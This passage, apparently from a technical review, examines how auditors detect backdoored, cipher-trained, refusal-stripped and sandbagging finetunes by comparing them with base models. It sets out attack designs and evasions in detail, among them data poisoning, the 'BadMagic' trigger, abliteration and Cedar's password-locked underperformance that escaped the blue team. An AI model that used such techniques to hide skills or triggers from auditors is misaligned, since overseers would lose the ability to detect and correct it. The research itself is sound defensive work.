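$$d(t) = \text{MLP}_{\text{suspect}}(e_t) - \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(e_t)$$

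It then lists the five vocabulary tokens whose scores $d(t)$ raises most. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after this MLP, so the logit lens skips no layers.

On the page for one backdoored model, a row shows that the finetune raises "invalid" at the token "test". None of the 22 clean finetunes that Bulut made for comparison did this, and the row's standardised score against them was 9.9. When Bulut compared each clean finetune with the others in the same way, the top rows scored between 5.8 and 14.2, so the score alone doesn't distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary change. A reader has to notice that "test" ends every host name in the example tasks and that "invalid" would send the requests somewhere else.

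The reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. It read the brief, the example tasks and the page, then returned up to three findings and a probability. A probability above 50% counted as a flag.

| Finetunes under review | Brief and page | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect to `.invalid` | Ordinary brief | 40 of 47 |
| Clean | Ordinary brief | 7 of 320 |
| Redirect to `.invalid` | Brief allows this redirect | 1 of 47 |
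| Redirect to `.invalid` | Brief allows a redirect to another domain | 42 of 47 |
| Redirect to `.invalid` | Rows showing the redirect removed | 0 of 47 |
| Redirect to `.invalid` | Same number of other rows removed | 41 of 47 |
| Harmless hidden rule | Ordinary brief | 0 of 16 |

In all 40 flagged models, the reviewer's first finding correctly described the redirect. Its verdict also depended on what the brief allowed. For one model, the probability fell from 93% to 5% when the brief allowed the redirect, although the reviewer still reported the change and marked it as covered. The reviewer flagged nothing once the relevant rows were removed, so it was not just guessing from the general look of the page.

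Another check doesn't show that the reviewer could tell a harmless "invalid" from a harmful one. Bulut trained 640 clean models on answers that contained `.invalid` hosts as often as a backdoored model's, but only where the task asked for such a host. The reviewer flagged five of these models. However, the base model already used an `.invalid` host whenever a task asked for one, so the clean models had nothing new to learn, and "invalid" hardly ever appeared on their pages.

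Bulut designed the page around this one backdoor, and it worked less well on others. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 redirects to `.localhost` and 11 of 16 redirects to a look-alike domain, but only 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request to another host and none of the 12 that changed a single character of the host name. When a different language model proposed the hidden rules, the reviewer flagged 2 of 16 harmful rules. The method seems to find rules that replace a whole token at a place the page examines. The ordinary brief also helped, because it explicitly ruled out changes to where requests go.

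### A script and a cheaper test

Once the page shows "invalid" at "test", little work remains, and a simple script might be able to do it. Bulut wrote one that looks for rows where a new word appears in a host name or a path. Over all the reviews in the main comparison, the script had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, against 92.8% for the language model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of models correctly flagged, among those that deserve a flag, and the share correctly passed, among the rest.

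The script and the language model each caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but the script flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones, while the language model flagged 7. The script's threshold also did not carry over to a model with 1 billion parameters, where it flagged 17 of 27 clean finetunes. The language model, with its prompt unchanged, flagged none of those 27 and all nine backdoored ones. This is a practical advantage, though 36 finetunes are a small sample.

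The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of reader. Bulut also compared the token probabilities that the base model and the finetune assign on the six example tasks and their reference answers. This takes only 12 forward passes because neither model generates text. A script lists the tokens that the finetune makes at least twice as likely as the base model does, and the same language model reviews the list.

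| Evidence | Backdoored full finetunes flagged | Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the weight change | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 |
| Comparison of outputs | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 |

The gap could be chance on full finetunes, but it is too large to be chance on adapters. Bulut's adapters changed only attention matrices, so the MLP in the last layer stayed the same and half of the page was empty. The other half listed a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 adapters. Bulut tested one page design and two kinds of adapter, so other ways of reading adapters from their weights might still work.

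None of the example tasks contained the trigger, but the comparison still worked because the backdoored models made "invalid" more likely before the end of a host name even when they chose "test". Diff Mining relies on the same kind of leak in ordinary web text. The team in the opening case could run this comparison on a few of its own tasks, and based on Bulut's evidence, it should do so before trying a more elaborate analysis of the weights.

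### How much of the data is poisoned

Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in the common test, but a real attacker could use a much smaller share.

Each of Bulut's backdoored models was trained on 200 poisoned examples mixed with 700, 1,600 or 5,200 clean ones, so the poisoned share was about 22%, 11% or 4%.

| Poisoned share | Backdoored models flagged from the weight summary |
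|---|---|
| 22% | 15 of 16 |
| 11% | 14 of 15 |
| 4% | 11 of 16 |

Every model in the table still followed the hidden rule on at least 95% of triggered prompts, so the backdoor was no weaker, but the reviewer had less evidence of it. Five of the seven missed models were in the 4% group, where a page had only one or two rows that showed the redirect. Six of the seven missed pages contained the word "invalid", a clue the reviewer passed over.

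Bao and colleagues found the same dependence on share in models trained to comply with harmful requests. They varied the size of the dataset and the number of harmful examples separately. The harmful share alone explained 92 to 97% of the variation in their score, compared with 61 to 76% for the number of harmful examples alone. Below 10%, their score still rose with the share but varied more from run to run, and the datasets in that experiment had only 100 examples.

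If the trace depends mainly on the share of poisoned examples, a backdoor trained with 200 poisoned examples among 100,000 should be far harder for auditors to detect than one trained with 200 among 5,400, even if it works just as well. Bulut did not test shares below 4%.

### How often a flag is right

A reviewer that catches 40 of 47 backdoored models and wrongly flags 7 of 320 clean ones sounds reliable. How far a team can trust a flag also depends on how common backdoors are. If a share $p$ of all updates is backdoored, and the reviewer flags a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of the clean ones, then the share of flags that are right is

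$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose a provider reviews 100,000 updates and 1 in 1,000 is backdoored. At Bulut's rates, the reviewer flags 85 of the 100 backdoored updates and about 2,185 of the 99,900 clean ones, so about 4% of the flags are correct. If 1 in 100 updates is backdoored, about 28% of the flags are correct.

If a team has reason to distrust its supplier and puts the chance of a backdoor at one in five before the review, a flag raises that chance to about 91%.

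Using the comparison of outputs, the reviewer flagged 46 of 47 backdoored full finetunes and 1 of 160 clean ones trained with separate seeds. At those rates, about 14% of flags would be correct if 1 update in 1,000 were backdoored, and 61% if 1 in 100 were. But with only one false alarm observed, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 3%, which would make the flags no more reliable than those from the weight summary.

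Suppose 1 update in 1,000 is backdoored and a reviewer catches 85% of backdoors. For half of its flags to be right, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about 1 clean update in 1,200. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, researchers would have to review about 3,500 clean updates without a false alarm. Bulut's 320 clean updates are a large sample for this field, but far too few to establish such a rate.

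Other auditors have the same problem when attacks are rare. Egler and colleagues built an agent that inspects finetuning jobs and has access to the training data. It catches about 50% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1 job in 1,000 is an attack, about 5% of the jobs it flags are attacks. They think such an agent needs a higher detection rate and fewer false alarms before anyone deploys it.

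False alarms may also be more common in practice than in these experiments. Bulut trained the clean updates on the same kind of task, and with the same settings, as the clean finetunes that the summary uses for comparison. Khilar's detector raised no false alarms under those conditions, but it flagged two of six clean models in a test that included a lower learning rate. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) measured false alarms on 37 harmless models published by others, including finetunes and merges. A detector for removed refusals flagged about 14% of them at the threshold that best separated them from models with refusals removed. One of the detector's two signals responds to any low-rank change in the weights, whatever its purpose. Hurtado recommends reviewing a flagged model rather than rejecting it.

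A second check is useful only if it makes its mistakes on different models from the first, so asking the same reviewer again would not help much. Bulut had 31 pages reviewed a second time, and every verdict stayed the same. Of the seven clean updates that the reviewer wrongly flagged, it flagged five again when given a different brief.

The content of a flag can help more than another vote. When the reviewer wrongly flagged a clean update, it mostly reported that an unrelated word such as "root" or "list" would replace part of a path or host name, and none of those pages contained "invalid". A finding that includes a plausible destination for stolen data deserves more attention than one about "list". A team can search its generated code for the reported change and ask the supplier about it, though the search may find nothing because the trigger may never have come up.

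Passing Bulut's review also lowers the chance that an update contains the redirect to `.invalid`. If 1 update in 1,000 is backdoored, the chance after a pass is about 1 in 6,600. This figure applies only to that redirect. The reviewer never caught a one-character change to a host name, so a pass leaves the chance of that backdoor almost unchanged.

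## Can comparison reveal a learned cipher?

Someone can finetune a model to handle encoded harmful requests, so that its training data and its plain-language answers both look harmless. An auditor comparing this model with its base is looking for a change that appears mainly on text nobody would normally type.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of weights, average activations or sparse dictionaries on a model trained this way. None of the five backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues used to compare methods involves a cipher. Egler and colleagues audited two cipher-trained models but left model diffing to future work. Most of what follows about these comparisons is therefore inferred from experiments on other behaviours.

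### Ordinary text

Learning a cipher should change little about how a model handles ordinary text. Encoded prompts look so different from plain ones that training can confine most of the change to them, and learning the cipher doesn't require the model to treat a news article differently.

Diff Mining might still reveal part of the code by listing pieces of encoded words among the tokens that finetuning made more likely, just as it listed "whale" for a model that mentioned whales only when triggered. An auditor could easily overlook these pieces, because the lists for harmless finetunes also contain word endings and stray fragments. Some encodings look like ordinary English and wouldn't add any strange fragments.

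A dictionary learns only from its training text, so one trained on web pages would probably have no latent for the cipher. Kassem and colleagues also train on the suspect model's answers to ordinary prompts, but that wouldn't help here, because a cipher-trained model answers those prompts in plain language.

### Encoded text

If the auditor happens to supply text in the right code, the two models should differ sharply, because only the suspect can read it. A simple way to measure this would be to encode a harmless passage $x$ and compare how well each model predicts it:

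$$D(x) = \text{loss}_{\text{base}}(x) - \text{loss}_{\text{suspect}}(x)$$

A much larger value for one code than for others would suggest that the suspect had learned that code. The auditor could try a list of well-known codes, using one forward pass per model for each. The list could not cover every invented code, since there are about $4 \times 10^{26}$ ways to rearrange the alphabet alone. No published experiment seems to have used this test on a suspect model.

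He, Sel and colleagues (2026) came closest to an activation comparison in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognise harmful conversations. They then tested it on encoded conversations, using activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from versions of it finetuned on five ciphers. The probe's AUC was about 0.60 on the original model, close to chance, and about 0.99 on the finetuned versions, almost as high as the 0.999 it reached on plain text. They did not retrain the probe, so the improvement came from the models. They conclude that once a model can decode a cipher, its activations reflect what the text means.

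An auditor might be able to read that meaning without knowing the code. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, finetuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a well-known cipher that turns "Paris" into "Cnevf". They applied the logit lens while the model answered 50 harmless questions, such as one asking for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. In the later middle layers, the lens's most probable token was often the English word the model was about to write in code. The match was best around layer 58 and much worse at layer 40.

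Fang and Marks also had a small language model turn these tokens into readable paragraphs, which recovered much of the reasoning without using the base model. But ROT-13 is one of the simplest ciphers, and they trained the model they studied on encoded versions of its own earlier answers, which may have kept its middle layers close to English. They warn that a code that emerged during reinforcement learning might not map onto English as neatly.

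Both experiments require the auditor to have encoded text, which a provider can get from the training file. Egler and colleagues built an agent that read a few examples from that file, worked out the cipher and sent the same encoded harmful question to both models. The base model replied that the message looked scrambled, while the finetuned model gave a harmful answer in the same code. The agent also succeeded, with more difficulty, on a code that hides its message in ordinary-looking text.

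The agent's detection rate depended mostly on access to the training data. At a threshold that gave 1% false positives, it detected 56.2% of the study's attacks when it had all its tools. When it could only question the two models, it detected 1.4%, hardly more than its false-positive rate. The attacks included six that don't use ciphers. A team that buys a finetuned model would usually lack the training data.

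### The weights

Training a model on a cipher changes its weights, as with any hidden skill, so an auditor can find differences from the base model's weights without having any encoded text. This matters more for ciphers than for other hidden skills because encoded text is especially hard to guess.

Khilar's scan, which scores tokens by how much finetuning changed the readers' response to them, might show signs of a cipher. Finetuning has to give the tokens in encoded text a new meaning in the suspect model, so their scores should rise. A short trigger raises the scores of a few tokens, whereas a cipher should raise the scores of a large group together, and a group of unrelated fragments would be a useful warning. However, Khilar's program would hide much of this group because it discards punctuation, digits and very short tokens, which an auditor looking for a cipher would have to keep.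 If the code is made of ordinary words, the group might not look odd at all.

The benchmark described below uses a 70-billion-parameter model because smaller ones reasoned poorly in cipher. Nobody knows whether Khilar's scan, which succeeded on much smaller models, works at that size.

Adapters may be another obstacle. The cipher-trained models in the two remaining experiments are LoRA finetunes, and the reviewer Bulut tested detected no backdoored adapters from their weights. It might do better on adapters that change more than the attention matrices.

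Even a perfect scan would find the cipher but not what it is used for. If most of the finetuning taught the model to read and write the cipher, and a small part taught it to answer harmful requests, the cipher training would probably account for most of the difference between the two models' weights.

### What the introspection adapter reported

Researchers train an introspection adapter on other finetuned models to make a model describe its own planted behaviour. Using the adapter requires neither the training file nor the cipher. *Introspection Adapters* reports a test on nine cipher-trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The adapter had not been trained on encoded text or on models that had lost their refusals.

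The researchers attached the adapter to each model and asked it a fixed set of plain-language questions. Another language model grouped the answers, looked for recurring claims and wrote five guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess matched that behaviour. Each of the nine models had five runs, and 26 of the 45 runs (57.8%) succeeded. Seven models had at least one successful run. Between 7% and 28% of the individual answers were correct, depending on the model.

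None of the reports mentioned a cipher. They described only its effect, that the model complies with harmful requests. The researchers don't find this surprising, because the ciphers' names appeared only in the users' messages during finetuning, so the models never learned to write them. That explains why the adapter didn't name a cipher, but not why no model reported answering in code, a skill all of them learned during finetuning.

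The omission makes a correct report hard to confirm. Suppose the adapter reports that a supplier's model follows harmful instructions without question. The team tries some harmful requests in English, and the model refuses them all. The team would naturally conclude that the adapter invented the behaviour, as it often does.

One published set of five guesses would give an auditor little guidance. The first guess was that the model plays down medical emergencies, a false claim this adapter often produces. The second, which was counted as correct, was that the model complies uncritically with requests. The fourth was that it refuses harmful requests inconsistently, and the fifth was that its tone is always negative. The grader knew which guess to look for, but an auditor would have to investigate all five.

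It is also unclear how often the process would produce the same guess for a clean model. The adapter was trained on a hundred finetunes with harmful roles, so it may report "complies with harmful requests" even for a clean one. The researchers give no false-positive rate for this test. Suppose 1 finetune in 100 contains a hidden harmful cipher. If the process reported uncritical compliance in 10% of runs on clean finetunes, only about 6% of all such reports would be right. If it did so in 1% of those runs, about 37% would be right.

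The test is good evidence that the adapter can detect a behaviour unlike anything in its training, but weak evidence that an auditor could use it to find cipher-trained models. A control model finetuned on the same cipher with only harmless answers would help check the result. If the adapter reported compliance just as often for that model, the 57.8% would be little evidence that it can detect compliance.

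### Watching requests instead

Probes have much higher detection rates, but they do a different job. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud et al., 2025) introduces CIFR, a benchmark for testing defences for finetuning services. It contains seven cipher-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B, along with ordinary finetunes for tasks such as general chat and questions about proteins. A defence should flag harmful encoded requests without interfering with the ordinary finetunes.

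Their probe reads the activation $h$ from layer 32 at the last token of the input and computes

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ again keeps the result between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. They trained one probe on eight finetunes at once, four with ciphers and four without, so that it couldn't rely on the peculiarities of a single model.

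The probe was more than 99% accurate overall. It flagged 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of the harmful requests in three ciphers that were missing from its training. One of these ciphers hides its message in ordinary-looking text. A separate frontier model, told to watch for coded messages, flagged 80.7% of the requests in that cipher, and the finetuned model flagged 88.5% when asked to judge them.

In CIFR, however, every encoded request is harmful, and the harmless requests are all in plain language. A probe that detected only whether text was encoded could get the same scores. Youstra and colleagues could also remove the direction the probe used, train another probe on what was left and repeat this about 100 times without losing accuracy. They interpret this as evidence that the model represents harm along many directions. But encoded text differs from plain text in many ways, so probes that detected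 the encoding could also produce this result.

In a steering test, pushing the model's activations along one of the directions made it comply with a harmful request in plain English, which suggests that the direction is connected with harm. In the published examples, though, a strong push the opposite way along the first direction also weakened the model's refusal, so the steering may simply have disrupted the model.

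Youstra et al. trained a probe only on plain text and found that it did poorly on ciphers, but adding a single type of cipher to its training helped a great deal. He et al. instead moved a probe from the base model to cipher-trained models without retraining it. Some of the disagreement may arise because Youstra et al. read only the last token, whereas He et al. combined evidence from many tokens across the conversation. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that position matters in models whose refusals weakened after harmless finetuning. A probe fitted to the original model still separated harmful from harmless requests when applied to the request itself, but its readings changed at the final token of the chat format, just before the answer.

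A provider could run such a probe on every request after deployment. But the probe doesn't use the base model for comparison and, like Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, it can flag the hidden skill only when someone uses it. A team deciding whether to accept a model would learn nothing from the probe unless they could write their own encoded requests.

### Harmless codes

People may also teach a model a code for good reasons. A puzzle publisher might want a model that writes in Morse code, and a company might train one on its internal shorthand. There appears to be no published test of whether any method can tell these finetunes from harmful ones.

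Most of the signals above would probably look the same for both models. The puzzle publisher's model would predict Morse code better than its base does, and its readers would respond more strongly to dots and dashes. A harm probe would also work better on encoded text, because the model has to understand a message before answering or refusing it. The improvement that He and colleagues measured would reveal that a model had learned a cipher, but not why it had learned it.

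A provider with the training file could try to find out what the encoded examples say by running the suspect model on them and reading its middle layers, as Fang and Marks did with ROT-13. It could also search for an instruction that would explain the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, did this with number sequences from a model that had been told to love a certain animal. They trained a set of vectors to stand in for the missing instruction, had the model put those vectors into words, and kept the sentences that made the number sequences most probable. The recovered instruction named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. With encoded examples, the search would probably need a model that can read the code, such as the suspect model.

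The most direct test is to send the suspect model harmful requests in its own code and see whether it refuses. Even this may not clearly distinguish a harmful finetune from a harmless one, because a model that learned a code for an innocent purpose may not refuse reliably in it. None of the five harmless finetunes in the study by Egler and colleagues used a cipher. The closest was a model finetuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data. It sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Egler and colleagues counted it as harmless but thought their agent was partly justified in giving it a high risk score.

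## Can comparison reveal disabled refusals or withheld skills?

Finetuning can also make a model comply with harmful requests written in plain language, either always or only when a trigger appears. In these cases the base model is a chat model that learned to refuse such requests, so the auditor is looking for refusal behavior that finetuning removed.

### How a model represents refusal

In 2024, refusal seemed to depend on a single direction in the residual stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computes this direction as a difference between two averages:

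$$r = \text{mean activation on harmful requests} - \text{mean activation on harmless requests}$$

Chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Deleting the part of their activations along $r$, at every layer and token, largely stopped them from refusing. Adding $r$ made them refuse harmless requests.

Later work found more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ such that every mixture

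$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

also controls refusal. It found sets of up to five directions in all the models it tested.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, though some were nearly perpendicular. If the similarity is 0.5, deleting one direction leaves $\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2}$, or 87%, of the other's length. Yet steering with any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The paper attributes this to a core of latents shared by all refusals, with other latents shaping the style of each kind. This fits the separate refusal latents found with crosscoders in Gemma's chat model. An auditor who checks only one direction could therefore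 miss a change to the others.

### Refusals removed outright

A few test prompts can expose a model that never refuses. Even a model that complies with only 80% of harmful requests has about a 0.03% chance of refusing five in a row.

Many public "uncensored" models come from abliteration, a technique that builds the deletion of the refusal direction into the weights. In its simplest form, it changes a writer to

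$$W_{\text{suspect}} = W_{\text{base}} - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W_{\text{base}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta W = -\hat r\,\big(\hat r^\top W_{\text{base}}\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. This weight difference has only one singular direction, and its left singular vector is the refusal direction itself, up to its sign. Newer tools remove several directions or treat each layer differently, so their changes are less tidy.

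Hurtado detects such models with two numbers, both averaged over the middle layers. One is the share of the weight change that lies along its strongest singular direction:

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}$$

The simplest abliteration gives $E = 1$. The other number compares how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are along the base model's refusal direction:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{gap in the suspect}}{\text{gap in the base model}}$$

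If the gap is 10 in the base model and 2 in the suspect, $\rho$ is 0.2, which suggests that most of the refusal signal is gone. Hurtado standardised both numbers and combined them into one score, then tested it on 57 uncensored models and 37 harmless ones. The last two columns of the table show the results on model families that Hurtado left out when setting the threshold.

| Signal | AUC | Uncensored models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
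|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gap | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Concentration of the weight change | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Both | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

The two signals fail on different models. The activation gap follows one direction at the last token of the prompt, so it can miss the removal of refusals when that involves several directions. It can also miss the removal in a reasoning model, where whether the model refuses may be determined only during the reasoning it writes after the prompt. The weight change remains concentrated in both cases, but finetuning a model to refuse more produces much the same change. None of the 37 harmless models had such training, so false alarms may be more common in practice.

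Hurtado decided which models were uncensored by sending them harmful prompts and having another model judge the answers. An auditor could run the same test without the detector. Looking inside the model would be more useful if it could reveal refusals that disappear only after a trigger, but the activation gap probably can't. A model with such a trigger still refuses harmful prompts that don't contain it, so $\rho$ should stay near 1 on those prompts.

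### Refusals that a trigger removes

Zhong and Raghunathan's weight-difference monitor catches most backdoors of this kind, but only once somebody uses the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether token readouts could reveal a backdoor before then. They used each of 313 harmful and 313 harmless prompts twice, once unchanged and once with the trigger "BadMagic" inserted at a random place. Their model learned to refuse the harmful prompts without the trigger and answer those with it. After a full finetune, it complied with 95% of new harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that didn't. The LoRA version complied with 73% of requests with the trigger and 5% of those without it.

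The trigger adds numbered steps and bold headings to the backdoored model's answers, and the rest of each answer depends on the request. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore looked for up to 15 refusal words that the backdoored model writes less often than its control when the trigger is present. The control learned to refuse every harmful prompt, with or without the trigger. The table gives the position of the highest-ranked refusal word among 72,558 tokens. If the tokens were ordered randomly, the highest-ranked of 15 words would be about 4,500th on average.

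| Method | Full finetune, backdoored | Full finetune, control | LoRA, backdoored | LoRA, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 11 | 63 | 14 | 82 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 7 | 44 | 1 | 2 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 1,540 | 674 | 6,568 | 1,416 |
| Diff Mining | 895 | 5 | 16,100 | 714 |

Refusal words rank near the top of the weight-difference readout for both the backdoored models and the controls. With the J++-lens, the two LoRA models are practically tied. The gap is wider for the full finetunes, but an auditor who read the first fifty tokens would find a refusal word in both lists. The readout shows that finetuning changed something about refusals, but not whether the model learned to refuse more, refuse less, or stop refusing after a trigger.

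One reason is that a singular direction has no fixed sign, so the auditor can't tell a rise in refusal words from a fall. Another may be the training data, because the backdoored model was also trained on 313 refusals written by another model. These could have put refusal words into its weight difference, as they did in the control's.

Diff Mining and the activation difference do preserve the sign of a change, but Petrowitsch and colleagues used them to list only what finetuning had raised. Refusal words ranked fifth in Diff Mining's list for the fully finetuned control, which had learned to refuse more, and 895th for the backdoored model. An auditor who took refusal words as a warning would therefore suspect the control instead of the backdoored model. Listing the tokens that finetuning made less likely may not reveal a lost refusal either, because a model that still refuses without the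 trigger may show no drop in refusal words on ordinary text.

The scan of the readers ranked "magic" first in both the backdoored models and the controls. Its lists also contained "phishing", "forgery" and "scam", which probably come from the harmful requests in the training data. To see which words change the model's behaviour, Petrowitsch and colleagues added every token in the vocabulary to three prompts and measured how much each one changed the start of the suspect model's answer, compared with the base model's. This test ranked the trigger 2nd in the full finetune and 19,424th in its control. It ranked the trigger 1,196th in the LoRA version, and no higher than 3,951st for any of the other four backdoors.

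An auditor could insert each of the readers' top words into a few dozen harmful requests and compare how often the suspect model refuses with and without the word. If neither "magic" nor "bad" reduced refusals alone, the auditor would still have to guess the combination "BadMagic".

### Harmless finetunes that weaken refusals

Ordinary finetuning often weakens refusals by accident, so testing each request with and without the candidate word also guards against a common false alarm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* measured this weakening in seven chat models, with 21 LoRA finetunes on each of three instruction datasets.

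| Training data | Finetunes with weakened refusals | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |

Finetuning on datasets for a single task mostly changed compliance with harmful requests by a few percentage points, although school mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one OLMo model. Full finetuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did, leaving models that complied with 41 to 84% of harmful requests.

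Harmful compliance also varies by chance. It typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26, among finetunes of the same model on the same data with different random seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also found variation among five models given the same kind of finetuning on Alpaca. It adds that counting refusals can miss changes in what a model writes when it doesn't refuse. After finetuning on Dolly, GPT-4o mini included a death threat in one answer, which the original model never did.

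The team in the opening case should therefore expect weaker refusals even in an honest supplier's model, since programming data weakened them in 15 of 21 finetunes. Suppose 1 supplier in 100 weakens refusals deliberately, and a perfect test flags every model whose refusals have weakened. If honest suppliers' models lose refusals as often as the 63 finetunes in the table, only about 1% of the flagged models would have been weakened deliberately. The team may want to reject or repair the others anyway, because users can exploit an accidental loss of refusals as easily as a deliberate one.

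### The sandbagging game

A withheld skill is harder to notice than a lost refusal, because the only sign is a low score, which a weak model would also get. Researchers call this concealment sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partners to test whether auditors could detect it. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to identify the ones that were sandbagging.

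| Model | Original model | What the red team did |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B | Made it imitate a much smaller model on most tests unless the prompt has a password |
| Oak | Llama 3.3 70B | Made it do badly on hacking challenges when the list of tools has its usual indentation |
| Baobab | Devstral Small | Harmless: taught it to overuse double negatives |
| Maple | Mistral Large | Harmless: taught it to switch languages at times |
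| Yew | Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless: added layers that do nothing |

The red team also gave Oak the same double negatives as Baobab, so an odd habit would not by itself mark a model as harmless. The rules required a sandbagging model to score at least 10 points higher on some test with its password than without it. A harmless model could lose at most 5 points on any test in the game.

The blue team had the suspect models' weights, could read their activations and could change any prompt. It also had Llama 3.1 8B as a weak reference model that it knew to be harmless. But it did not have the original models, and the rules forbade it from identifying them because it could then have compared their scores with those of the suspect models. The red team was not allowed to train its models against detectors that read activations.

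In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours without training any of the models and judged one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and recommended only Cedar for deployment. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers, which raised its result to two out of five.

Cedar escaped detection because the red team had trained it to match the smaller model's full output probabilities. Its mistakes were the ones a weaker model would naturally make, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its answers. Changing the prompt to bring out hidden ability didn't expose it either, because this raised the scores of some harmless models more than Cedar's. Yew did arouse suspicion, because its extra layers made it look like a large model and its real weakness therefore looked like concealment.

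Probes did better than reading answers. A probe for deception gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but double negatives also triggered the same kind of probe in Baobab and Oak. The blue team didn't trust the probe enough to act on its results.

Training was the most effective method. Cedar recovered its full performance after finetuning on one correct solution to a test problem, and the blue team changed its verdict. The same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 35 points, but the team ran out of time to try it. But harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, though they warn that skills may be easier to recover from password-locked models than from models that sandbag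 for other reasons.

### What the original models could have shown

The game provides little evidence about comparing a model with its base, because its rules prohibited that. An auditor with the base models could have started by giving each model and its base the same tests. Cedar would have scored far below its base on many of them. Yew's low scores would no longer have looked strange, because its base, which was the reference model the blue team already had, would have scored about the same.

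Scores would have been less helpful with Oak. Its password raises its score on the hacking challenges by 13 points, but harmless finetuning lowered Baobab's and Maple's scores on the same challenges by about 10 points, so the red team left that test out for those two. Oak also scored 8 points below its base on some reasoning problems with or without the password, so that loss was damage from finetuning, not a hidden skill.

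Comparing scores won't reveal a skill that finetuning added and then hid, because the base model would score badly too. The auditor could instead train both models on the same correct solution. If the suspect improved sharply and the base model didn't, the suspect probably had the skill already. The blue team could make this comparison only with its weak reference model, which itself gained 10 points on one set of reasoning problems.

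Taylor and colleagues compared the internals of some models with those of the originals after the game. The deception probe scored Cedar higher than the original Llama model, even after they accounted for which questions each had answered correctly. They also used a sparse autoencoder made for the original and found that latents for hedging and programming errors tended to be more prominent in Cedar and Oak. But the original's most active latent on the tests was about refusing unethical requests, although none of its answers contained an explicit refusal. An auditor could easily have mistaken that for a sign of sandbagging, even though the original was not sandbagging. The researchers also already knew which models were sandbagging when they made these comparisons.

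Training a new probe to separate the suspect from its base does not solve the problem. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that such probes detect finetuning in general and flag about 99% of the examples from harmless finetunes.

### Reports of withheld skills

*Introspection Adapters* tests its method on the password-locked models Cedar and Oak, using an adapter trained partly on other password-locked models. Of their answers, 33.0% included a claim of some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which have other hidden behaviours.

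None of the typical reports described what Cedar or Oak actually does. One, for example, was that the model answers current-events questions incorrectly without a password. The adapter seems to have recognised a password-locked skill and filled in the details from its training examples. For Oak, the adapter often reported the double negatives and other harmless habits instead. The researchers therefore dropped their usual grading for this test and counted any claim of hidden or reduced ability as a success.

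If 1 model in 100 withholds a skill, a single report of this kind raises the chance to only about 2%. A high rate over many answers would be stronger evidence, provided harmless models all have similar, low rates. The researchers could not check this for the 70-billion-parameter model because they had no harmless finetune of it, and they say a wider range of models might show more variation. Cedar and Oak may also resemble the password-locked models in the training set in ways unrelated to withheld skills, such as their style of answering.

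The paper says that the adapter gives a signal where existing methods found none, but training on one correct solution had already exposed Cedar. The adapter also had an advantage over the blue team, because using it requires knowing the suspect's base model. An auditor who knows the base model could also run the same skill tests on both models, which the blue team was not allowed to do.

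## How the methods hold up against someone who knows them

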